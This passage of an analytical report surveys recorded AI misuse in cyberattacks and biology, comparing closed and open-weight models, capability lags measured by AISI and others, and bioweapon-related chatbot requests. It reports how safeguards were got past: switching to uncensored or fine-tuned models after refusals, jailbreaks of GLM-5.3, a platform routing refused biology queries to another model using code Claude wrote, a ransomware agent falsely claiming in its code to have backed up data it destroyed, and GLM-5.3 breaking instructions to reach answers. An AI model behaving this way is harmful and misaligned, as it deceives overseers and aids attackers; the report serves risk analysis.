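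Cisco Talos describes a Spanish-speaking attacker who wanted to break into apps that handle cryptocurrency. When the first model refused to help, the attacker switched to an "uncensored" one, which completed the task. The attacker's agent then copied a database with details of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets, and prepared a withdrawal. Talos doesn't name either model. The second was probably open-weight, because uncensored models are often open-weight models that someone has trained not to refuse, but sellers also apply such labels to jailbroken closed models.

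This is the best evidence so far that a refusal can send an attacker to another model instead of stopping the attack. But it is only one case, and Talos would have had nothing to find if the attacker had given up.

Check Point Research also found criminal forum users advising others to run open models themselves to avoid monitoring. These discussions show interest, but not how many people follow the advice or what they achieve. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that the OALABS intruder could now do as well with an open-weight model such as Qwen 3.6. That may be true, but it is a judgement about what the model can do, and the intruder used Claude and GPT-5.2.

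### Attacks with an unknown model

Nobody has publicly established which model carried out the JadePuffer ransomware attack. Clark reports that the agent searched its first victim's server for access keys to steal for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google, but this does not show which model the agent itself was using.

The damage is better documented. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items on a company's server and deleted the originals and whole databases. It then demanded payment, but it had never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the items even by paying. The agent claimed in its code that it had copied the data elsewhere first, but Clark found no evidence of this.

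According to ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, Clark later clarified that a person had chosen the victim, set up the infrastructure and found the first credentials. Expel took the missing key as a sign that this person was unskilled. Sysdig's and Expel's accounts are compatible if a human made the decisions beforehand and the agent then did the technical work inside the victim's systems. On that reading, JadePuffer resembles the OALABS case in that the agent was competent at breaking in but the criminal was poor at making money from it.

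In July 2026 the same operator returned with new ransomware, which Clark (2026) describes in *JADEPUFFER evolves* as built to destroy AI models and their training data. Clark linked the two campaigns through an identical contact address. He estimates that replacing one trained model would cost a company $75,000 to $500,000, which is potential damage rather than a recorded loss. The AI model used in the second campaign is also unknown.

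The model behind the zero-day exploit that Google reported in May 2026 is unknown too. An attacker who already had a valid password could use the exploit to get past two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google alerted the tool's maker and may have stopped them before they began. This was the first zero-day exploit that Google believed someone had developed with AI, so it is important evidence of capability, though it adds little to the record of harm because Google reported no victims.

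### A hijacked AI tool

An attacker can also exploit an AI tool that the victim already runs. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, who had earlier broken into hotel-booking and financial technology companies. The criminal sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of data from one of them. The criminal then used an AI company's automated testing system to obtain the company's access keys for several providers' models, and used those keys to keep attacking the company while also attacking unrelated targets. A later campaign attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days to try to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed.

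The criminal used Claude for the attacks, so this was misuse of a closed model. But the theft of the keys also depended on the AI company's testing system, which held working keys and could be manipulated into revealing them. Anthropic does not name the model inside that system or quantify the company's losses.

### The cases by model and access

| Case | Model | Kind of access | Recorded result |
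|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude | Closed | Break-ins at government and infrastructure targets in several countries |
| GTG-20006 | Claude | Closed | Stolen email, drone technology and over 300,000 identity records |
| GTG-10007 | Claude | Closed | Stolen student and citizen records |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Claude | Closed, partly through stolen keys | Data from thousands of organisations; extortion |
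| GTG-50029 | Claude | Closed, through stolen keys | Access to at least 14 organisations; political data exposed |
| GTG-50020 | Claude | Closed, partly through stolen keys | Keys stolen from an AI company; about thirty AI companies attacked |
| OALABS intruder | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex | Closed, using stolen copies of Claude Code | At least 14 companies breached; no known profit |
| Groups reported by Google in February | Gemini | Closed | Research, coding and phishing |
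| LameHug | Qwen2.5-Coder | Open-weight, on Hugging Face's servers | Malware sent to Ukrainian officials |
| Operator reported by Hunt.io | Claude and Qwen | Closed, and possibly open-weight | Attacks across six countries |
| Attacker on cryptocurrency apps | Unnamed, then an uncensored model | Second model probably open-weight | Details of over 1,300 users copied |
| JadePuffer | Unknown | Unknown | 1,342 items made unrecoverable; databases deleted |
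| Zero-day reported by Google in May | Unknown, probably not Gemini | Unknown | Planned mass attack, possibly prevented |

LameHug is the only case here that certainly involved an open-weight model. Nine of the other twelve involved closed models, but six of those nine come from Anthropic's reports on its own customers and one from Google's. Outsiders documented the other two, the OALABS and Hunt.io cases, from an attacker's files. Those two cases and the wider collection of logs at Talos are better evidence of what attackers choose than the case counts in the table.

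There is also a practical reason to think the preference for closed models is real. Aaron Walton, an analyst at Expel, told Axios that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models require considerable expertise and computing power (Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*). An attacker can avoid much of that burden by using an open-weight model on someone else's servers, as LameHug's developers did, but this sacrifices some secrecy.

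## How much do open-weight models add to the cyber threat?

Most documented attackers used closed models, but the best open-weight models were clearly weaker at the time. Since June 2026, Chinese developers have published several open-weight models that come much closer to closed ones. How much these add to the threat depends on how far they trail closed models and whether attackers have a reason to switch.

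### AISI's comparison of July 2026

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the lag in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

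AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, and compared them with older closed models. It began with 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding flaws in software or breaking into a website. It rated 18 tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

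GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. The expert-level result is weak evidence because it is based on only eight tasks. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish on its own. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, AISI estimates. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 also matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled.

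V4-Pro did worse on this test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking, so V4-Pro lagged the best models by more than seven months. The range of 4 to 7 months describes the best open-weight model of the time, and others were further behind.

AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

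The open-weight models were cheaper to run, in V4-Pro's case very much cheaper:

| What AISI compared | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---:|---:|
| One run of 100 million tokens on a range | about $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| One run of 100 million tokens on a range | about $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $1.19 (V4-Pro) |
| One short task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
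| One short task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (V4-Pro) |

These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its actual costs may have differed.

The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results overstate what any of these models could do to a well-protected company. This affects the measured lag between open and closed models less, because both had the same advantage. AISI also made little effort to tune the open-weight models, so it thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

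The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, came to a similar view of GLM-5.2. It judged that the model probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

### Later measurements

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, overtook GLM-5.2 within weeks. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. UK AISI and CAISI also tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 turned none of these into the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code they like, while the leading models did so with an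 average of 20.

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, about three months after the strongest closed models of the spring came out. The most reliable closed models completed it in six or seven of ten. The lag therefore looks short when measured to an open-weight model's first success, but longer when measured to regular success.

Low prices can partly make up for low reliability because attackers can afford more attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But in a real network, failed attempts might alert the victim.

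In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a separate estimate based on its own index of cyber ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind in hacking than in other work, though the general estimate dates from May and covers earlier models.

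A model's ranking can depend heavily on the benchmark. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, the Chrome test also used to evaluate Kimi K3. Z.ai published these scores itself, and a developer can choose which results to emphasise.

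High scores may also reflect cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 succeeded at some multi-stage attacks but, in separate tests, broke its instructions to get the right answer.

The most recent comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). AISI tested both models on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. On the easiest, a small company network, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest range, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both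 completed.

Ten attempts are too few to rank two models this close together. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 11% to 60%, and two in ten with a rate from about 6% to 51%. The result supports AISI's word "comparably" but doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better.

| Open-weight model | Test | Level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---:|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
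| V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index | Best closed models at the time | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI's new ranges | Mythos 5 | 4 months to release, 5 to publication of the weights |

### Did open-weight models catch up on schedule?

The lag gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) on its own. It gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of the ranges it was then using. If the lag held, open-weight models would reach the April level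 between August and November:

April 2026 + 4 months = August 2026

April 2026 + 7 months = November 2026

Kimi K3 had not reached that level by late July, but GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, may have. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it has strong capabilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their conclusion needs independent confirmation.

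In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Epoch AI researchers Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 of computing each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. This is a serious ability, since every user is exposed until the update arrives. But building an attack from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where the problem is.

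Epoch AI's index does not show whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Counting back from that date would mean late March or April, but counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

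The case became stronger in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI found the model comparable to Mythos 5, which is a later model than Mythos Preview. The simple forecast seems to have been right. Open-weight models reached the April level in August if Fasano and colleagues are right about GLM-5.3, and otherwise probably in November.

Even so, one correct forecast doesn't show that open-weight models will match the next jump as quickly. AISI had good reason to warn in July that its result was "not predictive" of whether they would repeat the spring's jump. It had measured how quickly they matched closed models released up to February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances AISI had recorded. Competitors may need longer to copy such an advance if it depends on a new training method or far more computing power.

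The lag also depends on when companies release their models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American companies tend to take months to release a model, while Chinese ones keep improving theirs in the meantime. A lag counted from release dates therefore understates how far open-weight models are behind the strongest models inside American companies. If those companies released models sooner, the measured lag would grow even if Chinese developers worked as fast as before.

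Open-weight models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. AISI concluded in December that the gap had broadly held while openly available models had become more capable. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects today's best closed models to have open-weight equivalents in 2027. Adding four to seven months to December 2026 gives April to July 2027, which is consistent with that assessment but has the same weaknesses as the earlier forecast.

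### Why safeguards on downloaded weights do not last

Fine-tuning can remove a downloaded model's refusals because developers usually add them last, after the model has learned most of what it knows. That knowledge stays in the weights, so an attacker doesn't have to teach the model anything about hacking. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) notes that fine-tuning takes far fewer resources than training the original model. Only one person needs to fine-tune the model, because others can download the altered copy.

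In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that much depends on the checks made before release because a released model cannot be recalled. To illustrate a basic limitation of these checks, Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who said that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

Several recent open-weight models had few safeguards for an attacker to remove. An unmodified Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 also refused none of its offensive cyber tasks. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and none of these techniques worked on Claude models with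 their safeguards on. Anthropic, which makes Claude, benefits from that comparison, but the AISI and SaferAI tests also suggest that refusals in open-weight models are weak.

Z.ai's one precaution with GLM-5.3 was to hold back the weights during two weeks of safety evaluation with approved security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It then released the weights under a permissive licence. The delay gave those partners a short head start but put no lasting limit on what other users could do.

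### What Moonshot's filtering achieved

Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing cyberattack material from its training data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which was still above its predecessor's 33%.

Filtering therefore lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the 57.5 points it would otherwise have gained over its predecessor. The model still gained 48 points. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of the test, but an attacker who can try again may not be much worse off.

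Moonshot's own figures, from a single test, suggest that much of a model's hacking ability comes from general skill at programming and long tasks, which Moonshot wanted to keep. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot calls Kimi K3.1 Pro its most capable model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. The version that matched Mythos 5 in AISI's December test was the one with reduced hacking ability.

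This is weak evidence against filtering in general. Moonshot might have removed more if it had accepted a weaker programming model, and AISI's ranges may not require the skills that the filter removed. But a developer that wants an excellent programming model probably can't rely on filtering to prevent hackers from doing harm with it.

### Criminal markets for modified models

Meredith Burkart of the security company Halcyon told Axios that underground marketplaces offer jailbroken frontier models, "homegrown" models and tools that make sophisticated attacks easier to launch. Users of hacker forums regularly compare models and share ways to bypass their safeguards. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak.

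These accounts show that such products are offered for sale and attract some interest, but not how many people buy them or whether they work. Sellers also have reason to exaggerate. In 2025, De Gregorio cited Xanthorox as a specialised model designed to run on private infrastructure, but Google later exposed it as a front for jailbroken commercial models.

Free alternatives probably limit this market, since a criminal who can download an altered model has little reason to pay for the alteration alone. Sellers can still charge for the convenience of a model that is already running, connected to hacking tools and available without an account in the buyer's name. They can provide that equally well with a jailbroken closed model or a modified open-weight one.

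### Does ordinary hacking still need a frontier model?

Uren argued in June 2026 that "workaday hacking does not require frontier models anymore". His main example was the OALABS intruder.

AISI's July results support Uren on capability. GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, which the intruder used for most of his work. But a result for GLM-5.2 doesn't show that the much smaller Qwen 3.6, which Uren suggested, would have been enough. Uren also acknowledged that attackers could not simply ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign, and that experts benefited most. The OALABS intruder was not an expert, so switching to a weaker model might have set him back more than most attackers.

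Attackers have also kept using closed models for practical reasons. Products such as Claude Code and Codex come ready to use, with the model already connected to the tools it needs. Someone who wants the same from an open-weight model on their own hardware has to install and maintain it.

For the strongest open-weight models, that hardware is expensive. Forkast puts the weights of Kimi K3 at 1.4 terabytes. A common data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights alone would take 18 chips. GLM-5.3 is much smaller, at 320 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 160 gigabytes, which would fill five top gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each.

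Smaller open-weight models catch up with the frontier later than larger ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. If that is still true, a well-equipped home computer would be able to run a model with the general abilities of Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, by about November 2026. The estimate did not cover hacking, where open-weight models may take longer to catch up.

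Paying a company to run the model avoids the hardware problem and can be cheap. AISI's successful attacks with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 each. If failed attempts cost the same and three in ten attempts succeed, the average cost of a success is $42 ÷ 0.3, or $140. That is a small sum for most criminals, and the price advantage over closed models may not matter much. Attackers who run Claude on stolen access keys, as several of the documented attackers did, would save nothing by switching to an open-weight model. Those who meet few refusals, like the OALABS intruder, have even less reason to switch.

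These reasons explain the record up to the summer of 2026, but they may not hold for long. Anthropic's latest cases end in August, the month Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out later. One sign of change came in August, when Axios reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attackers may not have used an open-weight model, though, because open-source agent software can also run on a closed one.

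Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, makes the best case for treating open-weight models as the larger danger. He argues that no single difficult task, such as finding an unknown flaw, holds back most of the criminal economy, so criminals would gain more from a reasonably good agent that helps at every stage of an operation. If they ran that agent on private hardware, no company could watch or stop them. The documented attacks fit the first part of his argument, since most relied on familiar weaknesses and AI made the work faster. They also show that criminals could already get this kind of help from closed models.

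An open-weight model as capable as Claude therefore adds little except privacy for a criminal who can persuade Claude to help. It adds more for someone whose accounts a developer keeps closing. Open-weight models probably add the most when they provide abilities that closed developers restrict, such as those of Mythos 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro, available since November 2026 to anyone able to run it, performs about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests and refused none of the tasks.

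## What misuse of AI in biology has been recorded?

There is much less recorded evidence of AI misuse in biology than in cyberattacks, and none of the cases described here ended in a completed biological attack. Most of the evidence concerns scientists who used Claude for research that could also help a weapons programme, and ChatGPT users who asked how to make poisons and biological weapons. Another case is an alleged plot in India to poison people with ricin. Nobody has shown that the scientists meant any harm, so "misuse" may be too strong a word for their work.

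### Five research projects that used Claude

Much biological research is dual-use, meaning the same results could help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five dual-use projects by people in countries where the company does not offer Claude. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish evidence of this kind. It does not name the countries or institutions, and it does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

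| Research | Claude models | What Anthropic's classifier blocked | What Claude helped with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the chikungunya virus | Not named | The requests for help with a grant application | Later, editing research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Such work on stronger models | Study planning, data analysis and writing |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Opus 5 | Nothing | A complete grant application |
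| Venoms as a source of new drugs | Not named | Very little | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to improve them |
| Redesigned toxins | Not named | Very little | Research and progress reports |

Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne disease that causes fever and severe pain. The scientists wanted to study changes that could help the virus spread and evade immunity. Biologists call this gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new or stronger property. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked every exchange about the grant application. Anthropic investigated further because the scientists appeared to be civilians but the work was meant for a military research institute.

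Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude. It banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The operator also programmed the platform to send biology questions to another company's model when Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the operator had described the task as reducing unnecessary refusals. The classifier had blocked the requests it recognised, but Claude later helped edit documents about the chikungunya work, from which Anthropic infers that the project had gone beyond a proposal.

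The type of **bird flu** in the second case has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, but it does not yet spread efficiently between people. Studying how it adapts to mammals could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early. It could also show someone how to create such a strain, or lead to a laboratory accident. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The plan was at a very early stage, though Anthropic thinks the research group probably had samples of the virus.

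All of this took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models, because its classifiers block such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was limited and mostly clerical, but it also reports that Claude helped to design the study and decide which experiments to prioritise. Anthropic considers both models incapable of expert-level biology, so this advice may not have been very useful.

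A reseller's customer had Opus 5, a far more capable model, draft an entire grant application on **poxviruses**, the family that includes the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox, in about an hour. The model supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistical plans and what to do if an experiment failed. The applicant worked at a state-associated laboratory and said they had high-containment facilities.

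The classifier did not intervene because the stated aim was to weaken the virus by removing a gene. Knowing which gene matters is equally useful to someone who wants to keep or strengthen the gene's effect. This is the clearest example in the report of a strong model doing substantial scientific work on a dangerous family of viruses. But Claude only saved the applicant time on a proposal, and Anthropic does not say whether anyone funded the project or carried it out.

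The last two cases involved **venoms and toxins**. One researcher was using a catalogue of venom molecules to look for painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the catalogue also included some molecules that cause paralysis. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme. The projects involved part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a virus that causes haemorrhagic fever, and the researcher told Claude to describe these proteins vaguely in quarterly progress reports.

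Anthropic's classifier allowed most of this work because it is designed to stop novices from learning how to make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not experts from studying new molecules. Anthropic does not estimate how much Claude sped up either project. Across all its biological cases, it describes help ranging from organising documents to actually speeding up research.

### Why the purpose of the research is so hard to judge

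Anthropic argues that a sophisticated weapons developer would disguise the work as ordinary science, so an openly malicious request tends to come from an amateur. It cites Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist can therefore describe a project honestly without knowing that it contributes to a weapon.

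This is a good reason to look beyond the wording of a request, but it also makes it very hard to rule out misuse by any user. A hidden weapons project and an honest vaccine project may look the same to Anthropic. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence work, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). He was concerned because a military institution was doing gain-of-function research.

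Some of the other warning signs are weaker than they look. The users disguised their locations, but scientists in countries that Anthropic excludes have to do that to use Claude even for cancer research. The vague progress reports are more suspicious because their vagueness hid information from their readers as well as from Anthropic, but researchers may have ordinary reasons to be discreet about unpublished or sensitive work.

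Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. This search gives a better idea of what is typical than the five cases, which Anthropic selected as illustrations. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 35 had that potential, and it could count only activity it had linked to an institution.

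Anthropic concludes that scientists linked to certain states routinely get around its controls and use Claude for dual-use research, but it does not treat these cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat. The evidence of evasion is strong, since Anthropic could see the accounts and the disguised connections, but there is much weaker evidence that any of this research belongs to a weapons programme.

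### ChatGPT users who asked for weapons

On 25 July 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. The requests followed an upgrade to ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The Journal's sources included current and former employees of AI companies (Pearl, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, 2026). OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests were about poisons, so the number about weapons that spread disease was smaller than the reported total.

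The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some users received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers accurate enough to kill. *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술* (이, 2026), a Korean account of the Journal's findings, adds that not everyone who asked got such detailed answers and that the exact number who did is not public.

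OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of the users to the authorities, and US law did not require it to. One user had reportedly said that a poison could be used to harm a family member. 이 notes that it is unclear whether the users were preparing crimes or testing how ChatGPT would respond.

OpenAI told the Journal that it refers users to the police when it finds a credible danger in the real world. Among its published policies, *Our commitment to community safety* promises to notify law enforcement of an "imminent and credible" risk to others, and *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions possible referrals in "egregious cases". A test of imminence suits a slow project less well than a threat to attack a school tomorrow, because a person who is still learning how to make a toxin may be months away from being able to hurt anyone.

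The second policy also describes monitors that block biology answers that look unsafe. If the Journal is right, some dangerous answers got past whatever protections OpenAI had. The Decoder's summary suggests one reason. OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with little education create biological hazards, but lowered the rating that autumn even though employees had kept finding problematic answers after the model's release. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would hinder health researchers.

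The accounts of the Journal's investigation do not describe anyone who went on to make a weapon. How worrying the requests are depends mostly on how many of the users intended to act. For illustration, if there were 500 users and 2% intended to act, 10 people would have been dangerous. If 0.1% did, the expected number would be 0.5, so there might well have been none. Nothing published so far helps much in choosing between these percentages.

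### The alleged ricin plot in Gujarat

Ricin is a poison found in castor beans. It is not infectious, and international law also treats it as a chemical weapon, but it belongs in a record of biological misuse because a living organism produces it. If this record covered only germs, it would include no criminal cases.

In November 2025, anti-terrorism police from the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad. In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) charged him and two other men with planning to use ricin for the Islamic State group (News On AIR, 2026). According to Deccan Chronicle's *NIA charges three in ISIS bioterror plot*, investigators allege that the doctor turned his home into a secret laboratory and that the three men took direction from handlers abroad.

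Chavda's *અમદાવાદ* (2026) reports that the court refused the doctor bail in August, citing the home laboratory and the illegal pistol he was carrying. The refusal was not a verdict, and IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* noted after he was charged that no court had tested the charges.

The AI in this case was ChatGPT, a closed model. *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), an assessment by the private intelligence company Indago, states that the doctor used ChatGPT and ordinary search engines to research materials and where to get them. He followed detailed instructions from his handler to make the ricin. *Inc.* cites a report in *The Indian Express* that officials had recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history.

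A chat history would be good evidence that he used ChatGPT, and better evidence than investigators have in many cyber cases, but it would not show that he needed it. According to Indago, the most important technical help came from a person, and a search engine might have been enough to find suppliers. ChatGPT probably contributed little, although a full transcript could change that judgement.

The claim about ChatGPT also rests on Indago's assessment and press reports, not on a court finding. In a separate Indian case, over a car bombing that killed 11 people, the charge sheet itself records that one of the accused consulted ChatGPT and YouTube, according to The Hitavada's *NIA chargesheet reveals abuse of AI platform for ‘terror engineering’*. The charge sheet is a stronger kind of record, but a bombing is not biological misuse.

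*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) reports that investigators concluded the doctor in the ricin plot had not yet isolated any ricin, although Chavda's article describes him as "caught with" it. Alexe also cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, because the people involved generally produced crude and very impure ricin.

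Forty incidents in a little under fifty years is almost one a year, and nearly all of those years came before ChatGPT, so a ricin plot in 2025 is about what one would expect without AI. Alexe calls the doctor's use of a chatbot an early example of its kind. Such cases may become common simply because people now use chatbots for much of what they used to look up elsewhere. Chatbot use in a suspect's history would then be no more remarkable than web searches.

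### Demonstrations by experts and journalists

Much of the public concern about chatbots and biological weapons comes from tests by people who intended no harm. The best-known examples are in transcripts that *The New York Times* published in April 2026. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* describes conversations shared by Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which ChatGPT explained a way to spread a biological agent over a city, Google's Gemini ranked animal diseases by the damage they could do to farming, and Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin.

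In 2023, Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a deadly pathogen, and its instructions were accurate, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). He put the unassembled pieces in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a White House meeting on biological risks. The demonstration showed that an expert could get useful instructions and materials, but nobody assembled the pathogen.

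In response to the April transcripts, the companies said that many of the tests had used older models, that newer ones would refuse the most serious requests, and that the answers would not meaningfully increase an untrained person's ability to cause harm. Some scientists agreed that chatbots alone don't make biological weapons easy to produce, because making a viable virus takes specialised knowledge, equipment and repeated laboratory practice (Ynetnews, *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*). In one test, a chatbot wrote several thousand words resembling a protocol for producing a virus, but experts found technical errors in the text.

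Expert tests are good evidence about safeguards, because if Esvelt can get a dangerous answer, the model has not reliably learned to refuse. They are weaker evidence about what a novice could do, since an expert knows what to ask and can tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. They provide no evidence about how many people are trying to get dangerous answers.

Journalists have run similar tests. According to Inc., the British broadcaster LBC found in January 2026 that xAI's chatbot Grok would give instructions for making ricin. Alexe tried another chatbot, DeepAI, and got accurate background on a virus but nothing complete enough to act on.

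The OECD's incident monitor lists demonstrations and real use under almost identical titles. *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) is about experts whom AI companies had hired to look for weaknesses. *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) is about members of the public, some of whom may have wanted to use the answers.

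### Open-weight and specialised biological models

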